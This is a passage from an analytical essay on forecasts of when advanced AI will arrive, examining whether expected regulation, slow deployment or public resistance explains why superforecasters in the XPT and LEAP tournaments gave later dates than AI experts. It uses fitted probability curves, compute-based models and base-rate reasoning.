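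2. Fit a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It suits this purpose because waiting times can't be negative and may be very long. The median sets the centre at 24 years. The spread is (ln 75 − ln 7) / (2 × 1.645), or 0.72, since 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the centre contain 90% of a bell curve. The fitted 5th-to-95th percentile range is 2029 to 2101, close to the experts' own.
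3. Find the experts' chance of arrival by 2060, which is 38 years after 2022. On the fitted curve it is Φ(ln(38/24) / 0.72), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, and this comes to about 74%. The brake has to bring 74% down to 50%.

If the delay is certain, F(38 − *d*) must equal 50%. The experts' curve reaches 50% at 24 years, so *d* is 14.

If the brake has an even chance of taking hold, the average of 74% (without the brake) and F(38 − *d*) (with it) must be 50%. F(38 − *d*) is then 26%, which the experts' curve reaches after about 15 years, so the delay has to be about 23 years.

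If the brake stops AI indefinitely, the second term of the formula is zero. Then (1 − *p*) × 74% must equal 50%, and *p* is about 32%. A brake with a smaller chance than this can't move the median to 2060 however long it lasts. Other combinations lie in between:

| Chance that the brake takes hold | Delay needed to move 2046 to 2060 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14 years |
| 70% | 18 years |
| 50% | 23 years |
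| 40% | 27 years |
| 35% | 30 years |
| 32% | Indefinite |

These brakes are large, and shorter or less likely ones move the date less. On the same curve, a 20% chance of a ten-year delay moves the median by only a little over two years. A pause as long as the one in gene-splicing experiments would move it by less than a year, even if everyone were certain it would happen.

The results do not depend much on the fit. Using the nine AI experts' range, 2029 to 2100, leaves the 32% and the 23 years unchanged after rounding. The timing of the brake matters more, because a law can't delay a system that already exists. If no halt could begin before 2032, the experts' curve gives an 11% chance that AI arrives first, and the minimum chance of an indefinite halt needed rises from 32% to 38%.

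The formula also treats the brake as equally likely whether the technology comes early or late. Fast progress might frighten governments into acting, in which case most of the delay would occur when the technology comes early. It might also leave governments no time to act, and then an early arrival would escape the delay.

The experts were also free to count brakes, so the probabilities in the table are better read as the chance of a brake beyond what the experts had allowed for. If the typical expert had already included a 20% chance of a long halt, a superforecaster would need a total chance of 46% to reach a forecast of 2060, because the chance of no halt would be 0.8 × 0.68, or 0.54.

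By the same formula, disruption is unlikely to explain the 2023 AI Impacts result. Moving the median from 2047 to 2116, or from 24 years away to 93, would take an even chance of a delay of about 87 years. That figure is rough because AI Impacts fitted a different family of curves, but few researchers can have thought such a long delay was that likely. The other features of the question probably explain most of the gap.

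### What the ranges can show

Different explanations for the same median produce different ranges, so the superforecasters' range might show which explanation is right. The "slower technology" row of the next table multiplies every waiting time on the experts' curve by 38/24, as though the work were harder than the experts thought.

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
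| Certain 14-year delay | 2043 | 2060 | 2115 |
| Even chance of a 23-year delay | 2032 | 2060 | 2115 |
| 32% chance of an indefinite halt | 2030 | 2060 | Never |
| Slower technology | 2034 | 2060 | 2146 |
| Superforecasters' actual answers | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |

Two of the explanations fit the superforecasters' dates badly. If they had been certain of a delay, they would have seen almost no chance of advanced AI before the 2040s, yet their 5th percentile was 2035. They also could not have given a 95th percentile date if they had expected an indefinite halt.

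The Bostrom question is also evidence against a permanent halt as the explanation for the gap, because a permanent halt would cut the chance of AGI in the same proportion at every date. The superforecasters' probability was about a third of the experts' for 2030, 45% of it for 2050 and 88% of it for 2100. They differed from the experts mainly in expecting AGI later, which is consistent with either a temporary brake or slower technology.

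Of those two, the even chance of a 23-year delay comes closer to the actual answers, three years early at one end and five at the other. Slower technology is only a year out at the early end but 26 years out at the late end. This supports the brake only if superforecasters were as uncertain as the experts, in proportion to the time involved, and they may not have been. A lognormal curve with a median of 38 years and a spread of 0.61, the value implied by the superforecasters' own range, runs from 2036 to 2126 without any brake. A superforecaster who expected the technology to take longer and was slightly more confident about the timing would have given much the same answers as one who expected a brake.

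Each published percentile is the median of about 33 answers, so the range may not match any one person's forecast. A group in which some people expected a halt and others expected slow technical progress could have produced the same range. We can't tell from the ranges how many of the 14 years are due to brakes.

### A forecast with a price on each brake

Forecasts rarely give each brake its own probability, but *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does. This long essay was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had won prizes in several forecasting competitions, so neither fits neatly on one side of the divide between superforecasters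 and AI experts.

The contest organisers defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must be in use on a large scale by 2043, so regulation, slow deployment and public resistance could all delay the milestone. They divided the path to AGI into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

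| Technology, cost and production | Chance | Avoiding derailment | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing the algorithms | 60% | By human regulation | 70% |
| Getting AI to learn faster than people | 40% | By delay that AI itself causes | 90% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | By war | 70% |
| Cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | By pandemic | 90% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | By severe depression | 95% |
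| **Product** | **1.06%** | **Product** | **38%** |

Multiplying the two products gives 0.4%. They justify the 70% by arguing that people will feel their jobs and futures are unsafe once computers can think and talk at falling prices, that AGI will matter for national security, and that governments will act. "AI-caused delay" is a choice to slow down, which an expensive but superintelligent system might recommend to avoid a catastrophe. Both factors are brakes on development. War, pandemic and depression are also non-technical obstacles, but they are separate from laws, slow adoption and public opposition. The milestone requires large-scale use, but none of the ten factors covers the time organisations take to adopt a system.

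Going from 100% to 0.4% is a 250-fold reduction. The five derailment factors together lower the probability by a factor of about 2.7, and the technical and production factors lower it by a factor of about 94. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, the derailments account for about 18% of the reduction, regulation alone for 6%, and regulation and AI-caused delay together for 8%. So although these two forecasters, who are unusually pessimistic about the date, think regulation has a 30% chance of preventing AGI by 2043, most of their pessimism comes from running costs, learning speed, chips and robots.

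How much a brake changes a forecast depends on how hard the forecaster thinks the technology is. A brake that cuts a 1% chance to 0.4% lowers the forecast by less than one percentage point, but the same brake lowers it much more for someone who expects the technology to be ready. The curve fitted to the XPT experts' answers gives a 43% chance of advanced AI by 2043. Multiplying that by the two development brakes lowers it to 27%, and multiplying by all five derailment factors lowers it to 16%. The curve fitted to the XPT superforecasters' answers gives 17%.

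The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that the experts had allowed for none of these setbacks and the superforecasters for all of them, and it borrows probabilities meant for a much harder milestone. A fixed multiplier also overstates the effect on early arrivals, since a five-year delay to a system otherwise due in 2030 doesn't push it past 2043. Still, the calculation shows that brakes of the size Allyn-Feuer and Sanders proposed would matter to the XPT gap, and that a good part of their effect would come from wars, pandemics and depressions rather than regulation.

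Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any method that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover many routes, and that each estimate already assumes success at the earlier steps. For instance, they expect that in a world on its way to AGI, factories and power plants would be built much faster, and regulation and war would be more likely.

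The method is still unreliable when success at one step can make up for failure at another. Very efficient software, for example, would reduce the need for chips and power, so a shortfall in production would matter less. If the forecast allowed too little for this, the technical product should be higher than 1%, and the brakes would account for a larger share of the remaining pessimism. If the technical product were 10%, the five derailments would account for about 30% of the total reduction instead of 18%.

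## What forecasters wrote about delay

Regulation, slow deployment and public resistance would need something like an even chance of causing a 23-year delay, or about a one-in-three chance of stopping AI for good, to move a forecast of advanced AI from 2046 to 2060. Forecasters who thought such outcomes that likely would probably have mentioned them when explaining a late date. Participants in both XPT and LEAP had to write down their reasons. If these obstacles explain why the two groups gave different dates, participants should mention them often, and superforecasters should do so more often than AI experts.

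### Sorting the tournament's arguments

Each XPT team summarized the main arguments its members had made on a question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* condenses these summaries into a list of arguments for earlier and later dates, with supporting quotes labelled by team and question. The quotes for later dates come from nine teams and six questions: when advanced AI will arrive (the question that produced the 14-year gap), whether Bostrom will affirm AGI, two questions about catastrophes caused by AI, one about the computing power of the largest training run, and one about the money spent on it.

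The list has 15 arguments for later dates, not counting one rebuttal. The table below sorts them into seven classes and counts the write-ups quoted in each. A write-up is one team's text on one question, and 24 of them supplied at least one quote. A write-up counts at most once per class but can count in several classes. Each quote goes into the class that fits its heading in the post.

| Reason for a later date | Write-ups (of 24) | Write-ups on the arrival date (of 6) | Teams (of 9) |
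|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| Poor record of past predictions | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| War, catastrophe or economic downturn | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Limits on data, computing power or spending | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Legislation, pushback or deliberate slowing | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Attacks on AI systems | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| We live in a simulation that prevents AGI | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every team quoted on the arrival date gave a technical reason. Across all the questions, the most common reason was that larger versions of current systems won't be enough and a new method will be needed. One team compared the problem to driverless cars, where roughly the first 90% took about 10% of the work. Others doubted that a single system would soon combine all four abilities in the question.

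Two teams pointed out that somebody has to choose to run the tests. A laboratory with a very capable system might see no reason to show that it can learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, and researchers might move on to a different game. This could delay the milestone by years without any technical problem, regulation, slow adoption or public opposition. The table counts it as technical difficulty because the post puts both teams' passages under the difficulty of generalising. A few of the 14 years may therefore come from the question's requirement that someone run the tests.

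The eight write-ups about past predictions argue that people who forecast AI have usually been too optimistic. Two teams name Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author known for predicting early dates, and two say that Metaculus forecasters also tend to be too optimistic.

Only two write-ups mention laws, pushback or deliberate slowing. One, on the computing power of the largest training run, lists "legislation or pushback against AI" as a possibility if people come to fear that AI threatens humanity. The other, on when advanced AI will arrive, mentions "intentionally slowing down progress" as a further reason for a later date, without specifying whether governments or companies would do the slowing. Neither passage gives a probability or a length for the delay.

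Three teams supplied 13 of the 24 write-ups, and some teams pasted the same passage into their texts on several questions. Counting teams instead of write-ups removes the repeats and narrows the contrast, since eight of the nine teams gave a technical reason and two mentioned legislation, pushback or slowing. One team expected attacks on AI systems from governments, criminals and protesters, and alluded to the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. This case is borderline because sabotage by protesters would be societal resistance, but most of the passage is about security flaws. Including it would raise the count for legislation, pushback or slowing to four write-ups and three teams.

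The quotes are also a small selection from more than five million words. The post covers only the main arguments, so it probably omits reasons that few people raised and may understate how often forecasters cited regulation, slow deployment or public resistance. But a team whose members saw a one-in-three chance of a permanent halt would be very unlikely to give it only half a sentence. The published arguments for later dates on the question behind the 14-year gap are mostly about how hard the technology is.

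Participants considered regulation mainly when they thought about danger. In a companion post on the risk from AI, Hadshar reports that some participants expected rules to reduce the danger and others expected them to fail. The post also gives three main reasons why advanced AI might not arrive in time to cause a catastrophe: the limits of scaling, attacks on AI systems, and the poor record of past predictions. Regulation is not among them. This makes sense because a rule that keeps AI away from power stations, for example, would make it safer without delaying its invention.

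### Whose arguments the teams recorded

The team write-ups can't show whether superforecasters in particular expected regulation, slow deployment and public resistance to delay advanced AI. The teams mixed superforecasters with experts only from the third stage on, and the post on timelines doesn't identify the stage at which they wrote the texts it quotes.

If the teams were mixed by then, a phrase such as "some team members think" could refer to superforecasters or experts, and a write-up might include an argument because one group wanted to record what the other had claimed. If the teams were still separate, each quote would come from one group, but the post identifies teams only by number. Either way, readers cannot attribute the two passages on legislation and slowing to superforecasters or the technical arguments to experts.

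The write-ups also don't show how many members agreed with an argument. Team summaries have to include minority opinions, and many of the quotes begin with a warning such as "not everyone agrees". A reason that one person raised can therefore take up as much space as one that persuaded the whole team.

The two groups may have responded differently to the discussion. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by about 38%, while that of AI experts' dates rose by about 35%. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42% for superforecasters and roughly tripled for AI experts. Superforecasters may have persuaded one another, or moved towards the middle of their group because they expected it to be right. The expert figures come from so few people that one participant's change of mind could account for most of the increase.

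### What slow and fast forecasters wrote in LEAP

Each LEAP rationale was written by one person whose group is known. In the first three waves, panellists wrote 1.7 million words, more than 600,000 of them by experts and superforecasters and the rest by the public. Comparing these rationales could show directly whether superforecasters cite regulation, slow deployment and public resistance more than computer scientists do.

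For each question, Murphy and colleagues compared the rationales behind high forecasts with those behind low ones and described the reasons each side tended to give. The highlights in their paper draw on experts' rationales and use words such as "many" and "a few", instead of counts, to describe how common a reason was. The analysis therefore explains why some people expect less from AI than others, but it doesn't show which group those people belong to.

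These are the reasons that slow forecasters gave on eight of the questions, with any non-technical delay in the last column:

| Question | Reasons given for a low forecast | Non-technical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | The fastest gains are over, and current designs have basic limits | None |
| General pace of AI progress to 2030 | Too little good training data, costly computing and energy, need for a new approach | None |
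| AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Current AI can't produce new concepts, and mathematicians have solved only one of the seven in 25 years | Waiting period in the prize rules |
| Driverless cars' share of ride-hailing trips | Companies have promised too much, and each region needs separate tuning | Slow expansion, mostly for technical reasons |
| Share of scientific papers that use AI | AI is unreliable and hard to interpret | Researchers resist change |
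| Share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs | Good early trial results may not last | Approval takes more than ten years |
| Daily use of AI companions | Only some lonely people would want one | Most people prefer human company |
| AI's level on the Technological Richter Scale in 2040 | Growth will level off, and the benefits to ordinary people are unclear | Regulation |

Forecasters who expected slow progress wrote mostly about the technology when a question was about what AI will be able to do. They also wrote about regulators, habits and professional resistance when it was about how much people will use AI or how far AI will change society. The XPT question about advanced AI is closer to the first kind, so its rationales should be mostly technical, whether or not the forecasters were generalists.

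The wording of the Millennium Prize question turned it from a question about capability into one about procedure. Seven famous mathematical problems each carry a prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, whose rules require at least two years between publication of a solution and the award. In the only case so far, the wait was more than seven years. Many forecasters who gave low probabilities argued that this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible, however good AI became. Another panellist expected the main delay to come from researchers, who would need time to accept that alternatives to today's language models were worth studying. That delay would have a non-technical cause, but it would not involve laws, customers or public protest.

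Forecasters who expected fast progress mostly extended recent trends. They pointed to test scores that had jumped every few months, to METR's finding that AI models could complete longer and longer tasks, and to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Some also mentioned institutions as a reason to expect faster progress. On drugs, several noted that regulators can issue emergency authorisations in a crisis, and on electricity, some expected competition with China to drive construction. A count of rationales that mention regulators would therefore include some people whose forecasts were high.

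### Whether generalists cite brakes more

The published analyses don't break down forecasters' reasons by group, so nobody can yet say whether superforecasters cite regulation, slow deployment or public resistance more often than computer scientists, economists or policy experts do. The available evidence is indirect and gives little support to the idea that they do.

Experts do consider possible brakes on AI. The remarks about drug approval and about researchers who resist change came from the expert panel. To explain why the median expert expects slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, Murphy and colleagues quote, among other rationales, one expert's argument that major systems take longer than four or five years to change and that even unexpectedly fast advances in AI would meet unforeseen barriers. The brake explanation attributes this kind of caution to generalists, but this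 argument came from a specialist.

Differences between fields are hard to find too. If economists and policy experts gave much more weight than computer scientists to regulation, slow deployment and public resistance, their forecasts should usually be lower. Murphy and colleagues compared the four expert communities in pairs on 68 forecasts where a higher number clearly meant either more or less AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The communities are small, so the test could miss moderate differences, and the combined figure could hide a real difference on the few questions about adoption. The results still suggest that any extra concern about these obstacles among economists had no large effect on their forecasts overall.

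Superforecasters gave somewhat lower forecasts than experts in 2025. Across 68 forecasts made by both groups, the difference was not statistically significant in 69%, superforecasters expected less progress in 26%, and they expected more in 4%. These figures don't show why superforecasters expected less. Their forecasts for driverless cars were well below the experts', which fits the idea that they expected slow deployment. But the median superforecaster expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, compared with 25% for the median expert. Forecasters who expected slow progress had named the approval process as the main obstacle on that question, so a general habit of adding years for regulators would have lowered the superforecasters' answer.

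The most direct question about delay came in Wave 8, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its summary of the wave mentions the question but does not report the answers, either for the whole panel or by group. Even if superforecasters named regulation more often than experts did, that result would need careful interpretation, because superforecasters gave an earlier date for AGI in that wave.

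The 2040 deadline also makes the answers harder to interpret. The experts' AGI forecasts in the same wave imply only about a 20% chance by 2039, so most panellists were explaining why something they thought unlikely would not happen. That kind of question encourages a long list of obstacles. Someone who expects AGI in 2042 and someone who expects it in 2090 could both name regulation as a reason it won't arrive by 2040.

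Researchers could settle the question with the texts LEAP already has. They would need to remove forecasters' names and group labels, have several readers mark every reason for delay in each rationale, and compare the groups on the same questions. They would also have to correct for length, because superforecasters wrote about 1.7 times as much per person as experts in the first three waves. Superforecasters wrote roughly 140,000 words in total and experts about 460,000. Experts' rationales averaged 92 words.

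Suppose every 100 words of a rationale have a 20% chance of mentioning regulation, whoever writes them. An expert's rationale of 92 words would then mention regulation about 19% of the time (1 − 0.8^0.92), and a superforecaster's rationale of 160 words about 30% of the time. Superforecasters would seem much more concerned about regulation even though both groups thought about it just as often.

### Why mentions don't measure weight

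Even a careful count would show only how often people mention a reason, and a reason that everyone mentions can have almost no effect on a forecast. Suppose ten forecasters all start from the curve fitted to the XPT experts' answers, which has a median of 2046. Each writes that regulation might slow AI and gives a 10% chance of a five-year delay. By the formula for turning a brake into years, this makes their median about half a year later.

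Six of the ten forecasters also write that current methods will probably fail. They see a 60% chance that AI will need a new approach that takes another 20 years to find, which moves their median to about 2060. All ten mention regulation, but it would account for about half a year of the group's later date. Doubts about current methods would account for almost all of the rest.

In the XPT write-ups on the Bostrom question, one team wrote that the most likely reason for AGI to remain unconfirmed in 2050 or later was a catastrophe, unrelated to AI, that set humanity back by years or decades. The accompanying forecasts were 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050, which left no probability for such a delay. The table above counts this passage the same as every other argument for later dates.

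The risk of human extinction mainly affects the late end of a forecast for advanced AI. The team whose latest date was "never" put the long-term chance of extinction above 5%. A 5% chance that the milestone never arrives leaves the 95th percentile without a date, but it would move the median of the experts' curve by only a little more than a year. The extinction argument therefore explains little of the 14-year gap, although readers who saw "never" beside "extinction" could easily think it mattered more than any other.

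The same reason can also support opposite forecasts. Another team wrote that wars might halt AI development or equally might speed it up through an arms race. The post lists this sentence among the reasons for both earlier and later dates.

Forecasters can also reach the same number for different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in LEAP's fourth wave, from November and December 2025, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions but very different reasons for them. Some attributed the high value of AI companies and the rapid construction of data centres to a financial bubble. Others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring more people. Two groups can likewise cite much the same reasons and still differ by 14 years.

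The extra pay for good rationales in XPT and LEAP may add to the problem. LEAP's organisers keep their judging criteria secret, but both schemes encourage people to choose reasons that will convince a reader. A technical argument with a trend line and a reference may look more convincing than a hunch that governments will step in, even if the hunch affected the forecast more. Regulation, slow deployment and public resistance could therefore matter more than the rationales suggest. Forecasters who add years because past predictions of AI were too optimistic may also be allowing for these delays without naming them, since those predictions may have failed partly because institutions were slow.

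A conditional forecast shows how much a factor matters to forecasters better than a count of how often they mention it, because they have to change one assumption and give a new number. Hadshar describes how the XPT follow-up survey collected such forecasts of the danger from AI. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.225%. When superforecasters were told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the median rose to 1%. Among AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. The timing of AGI evidently mattered a good deal to both groups' fears.

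Forecasters could be asked when advanced AI would arrive if no government, company or public movement slowed its development. The difference between that date and a person's ordinary forecast is how many years of delay they expect from these causes. If superforecasters' answers moved much closer to the experts' under that assumption, expected delay would explain much of the gap, even if superforecasters rarely mentioned regulation in what they wrote.

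## Technical forecasts and base rates as rival explanations

XPT participants were not asked when advanced AI would arrive without regulation, slow deployment or public resistance, but they did forecast the future price of computing power, how much companies would spend on it and how fast algorithms would improve. Two published models turn forecasts like these into a date for transformative AI (TAI), and neither has a term for any of those three obstacles. If superforecasters' figures give a later date than experts' figures in the same model, the groups probably disagree about technology and spending, whatever they think about the obstacles.

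### From computing power to a date

Ajeya Cotra published the biological anchors model in 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy. She first estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods. Nobody knows this number, so she used a very wide range of guesses drawn from biology, including the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime and the computation performed over all of evolution. In the model, better algorithms lower the requirement each year, while companies spend more on training and each dollar buys more operations. In 2020 she assumed that the budget in 2025 would be $1 billion and that each dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations, for a total of 4 × 10^26. The model's probability of TAI by a given year is the total weight she gave to the guesses that a company could afford to meet by then. That probability was about 46%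 for 2050, which was also Cotra's own median date for TAI. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar replaced some of Cotra's figures with the median forecasts of the 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered the most similar questions.

| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
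| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the computing needed | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |
| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median date for TAI | 2050 | About 2090 |

The superforecasters' most optimistic values bring the date forward to about 2065, and their most pessimistic ones push it past 2100.

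Growth in spending makes the biggest difference. Cotra estimated that a company might spend $100 billion on computing for a single training run in 2040. Extending the superforecasters' figures to the same year gives about $130 million, which is more than 700 times less. The price of computing makes the second-biggest difference. Over 25 years, computing becomes about 1,000 times cheaper at Cotra's rate and about 70 times cheaper at the superforecasters' rate.

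Some of the disagreement about prices comes from how the question was defined. XPT asked for a chip's retail price at launch, whereas Cotra allowed for bulk discounts and for chips becoming better suited to AI. She also put more weight on new technologies such as optical computing. But the superforecasters' rate looks slow even compared with past improvements in ordinary chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that the computing a dollar buys doubled about every three years for the best graphics processors, the chips that companies use to train AI.

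### Superforecasters' figures against experts' figures

The XPT gap was between two groups of participants, so the disagreement with Cotra can't explain it. Hadshar therefore also ran the model with the experts' forecasts. Between 14 and 21 experts answered each question, but only five or six were AI specialists, so the comparison uses experts from every field.

The experts' forecasts were closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, by around a factor of ten, but the model gave similar results for both groups. The results differed noticeably only when Hadshar used each group's most optimistic values, which gave a 51% chance that TAI would be affordable by 2050 for experts and 32% for superforecasters. In this model, the two groups' typical forecasts about prices, spending and algorithms don't differ enough to produce very different dates.

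A second model gives a different answer. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, released its Direct Approach model in May 2023. It works much like Cotra's, but estimates the computing needed for TAI from scaling laws, the measured relationship between the resources used to train an AI model and how well it performs. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, compares three sets of inputs:

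| | Epoch's defaults | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, in powers of ten | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Chance of TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance of TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Median date for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

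The superforecasters' date for TAI is 13 years later than the experts', almost the same as the 14-year gap between their dates for advanced AI. The match could easily be a coincidence, because TAI is a different milestone and about a third of the experts specialised in neither AI nor existential risk generally. It is therefore weak evidence that the gap for advanced AI comes from different technical forecasts.

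Different assumptions about spending growth, closely followed by those about algorithmic progress, explain most of the gap between Epoch's defaults and either XPT group. The two groups differ from each other mainly on algorithms. At the middle of each range, thirty years of growth would make the experts' algorithms about 20 times as efficient as the superforecasters', but would produce only about a threefold difference in spending.

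The forecasts for algorithms are a poor guide to what people thought about AI in general. The question was about the efficiency of training a system to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One team pointed out that nobody had submitted new entries to OpenAI's public table of such results, and the lowest forecasts assumed that nobody would work on the problem any more. Some of the 13 years may therefore come from doubts that people would keep working on this one problem, which have little to do with technical pessimism or with regulation, slow deployment and public resistance.

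This probably also explains why the two models disagree. When Hadshar slowed the superforecasters' algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.7 in the biological anchors model, the results hardly changed, so that model is insensitive to the input on which the two groups differ most. Depending on the model, the forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms can explain almost none or nearly all of a 14-year gap.

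### Brakes inside a spending forecast

A low spending forecast may reflect expected regulation as well as technical or economic views. Suppose a superforecaster thinks that, without interference, the cost of the largest training run would double every five years and reach about $1.3 billion in 2050. They also expect governments to restrict large runs, so they answer $300 million, which is roughly what the superforecasters' median implies. In the model, that answer would count as pessimism about the economics of AI, even though the forecaster lowered it because they expected regulation.

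The written arguments give little sign that this happened often. One team did mention legislation when forecasting the computing power of the largest run. On spending, the reasons for low forecasts were mainly commercial and technical:

- training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years;
- large technology companies were cutting costs;
- a shortage of text would keep language models small;
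- recent spending might have been "researchers showing off".

Teams said governments might raise spending through a national effort like the Manhattan Project or because of rivalry between the United States and China. On chip prices, they mentioned a war over Taiwan and a global downturn, which are non-technical obstacles but not forms of regulation, slow deployment or public resistance.

Regulation is even less able to explain the starting figure. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch estimates that OpenAI had already spent about $50 million training GPT-4 by August 2022, two months before the forecasts closed. Future laws could not reduce money already spent, so the error must come from missing information, since nobody outside the company knew the cost. The experts' figure of $60 million was only slightly above Epoch's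 estimate. If the spending forecasts include a slowdown from regulation or resistance, it must be in the growth rate, but the low growth forecasts mostly came from applying a modest multiplier to current costs.

### What the models leave out

With the superforecasters' inputs, the biological anchors model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070. In the follow-up survey, the superforecasters themselves gave 3.75%. The Direct Approach model leaves an even wider space, since its figure for them is 53%. Experts were also far below the model, at 16% against 65%. (One passage of Hadshar's post gives 35% and 46% as the two Direct Approach figures, but the tables and a later check both support 53% and 65%.)

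One way to compare the two leftovers is to treat each stated forecast as the chance that enough computing power is affordable multiplied by the chance that everything else TAI needs also happens. The second chance is 3.75/53, or about 7%, for superforecasters and 16/65, or about 25%, for experts. The forecasts differ by a factor of 4.3, with computing inputs accounting for a factor of only 1.2 and the leftovers for the other 3.5.

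These factors are rough because the forecasts behind them are inconsistent. The experts gave a 16% chance of TAI by 2070 but only a 10% chance of the same growth in output by 2100, which is impossible because any growth reached by 2070 also counts as reached by 2100. Superforecasters made a smaller mistake of the same kind, with 3.75% and 3%. Capping the 2070 answers at the 2100 answers changes the leftover factors to about 6% for superforecasters and 15% for experts, so the superforecasters' factor is still much lower.

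Several things could explain that gap. The most obvious is that XPT had no question about how much computing TAI needs, a very influential input in Cotra's model. A superforecaster could accept every price in the table and still think comparisons with brains are meaningless. Many participants also expected AI to need a new method, and a bigger budget doesn't guarantee that anyone will find one.

Another possible explanation is the time between the arrival of very capable AI and a jump in world output. Superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, so part of the shortfall comes before AGI (from 35% to 13%) and part after it (from 13% to 3.75%). Slow adoption and public opposition could have the most effect on the second part, which the XPT question about advanced AI doesn't cover.

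Some of the remaining gap comes from inconsistent answers. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI a chance of 50% or more by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Two more years can't justify a difference that large, so the wording of the question must have mattered.

Some forecasters may also hold a more general belief that very large changes take a long time. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute organised a structured debate among 22 people, some worried about the risk from AI and others sceptical of it. According to the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the two sides' forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points. Their median forecasts that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years were closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. These forecasts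 are only indirect evidence about dates, because they concern harm and the thousand-year forecast covered a wider range of outcomes, but they suggest that the sceptics were not dismissing the technology altogether.

### How a base rate lengthens a date

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Forecasters commonly start from it, then consider what is special about the current case. For AI, one available record is the long list of predictions whose dates proved too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. A forecaster who remembers such cases may add years to a prediction of 2046 without having any particular obstacle in mind.

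The simplest way to get from the experts' 2046 to the superforecasters' 2060, without assuming any delay from regulation, slow deployment or public resistance, is to lengthen the predicted wait. A forecaster who thinks such waits usually turn out about 60% longer than predicted would make that adjustment.

A forecaster could also use a base rate, which ignores the experts' reasoning. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. In one version, after *n* years without success, the chance of still having no success after *T* more years is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 1 + *T*). AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so *n* was 66 in 2022. The chance of success then reaches 50% after 67 more years, in 2089. A forecaster who gave this rule 63% of the weight and the experts' curve 37% would also arrive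 at 2060.

The second method fits the superforecasters' range badly. It implies a chance of about 17% by 2035 and 73% by 2120, while the superforecasters gave 5% and 95%. Stretching the wait comes much closer, and gives the same dates as the "slower technology" curve. If superforecasters reasoned from the record of failed predictions, they probably used it to adjust a technical forecast rather than replace one.

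Forecasters can also skew a base rate unintentionally through their choice of starting year. If the count starts in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the current wave of AI, Laplace's rule gives a 50% date of 2033 instead of 2089. A trend is a kind of base rate too. On the ImageNet question, one XPT team gave the base rate as a doubling of efficiency about every 16 months, and extending it led to high forecasts. Another team argued that such fast growth usually returns to the average. On spending, superforecasters expected growth of 6–11% a year, although recent growth had been several times faster, so they clearly didn't extend the trend.

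A base rate can reflect slow institutions if they caused past predictions to fail. But predictions about what machines will be able to do have failed more for technical reasons than because of regulation. Simon's, for example, failed because nobody in 1985 could write the software. A forecaster who gives a later date because of that record is mostly being pessimistic about the technology.

Superforecasters' caution seems to extend beyond AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts on most of the tournament's questions, though the two groups disagreed most about AI.

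### What the results to 2025 show

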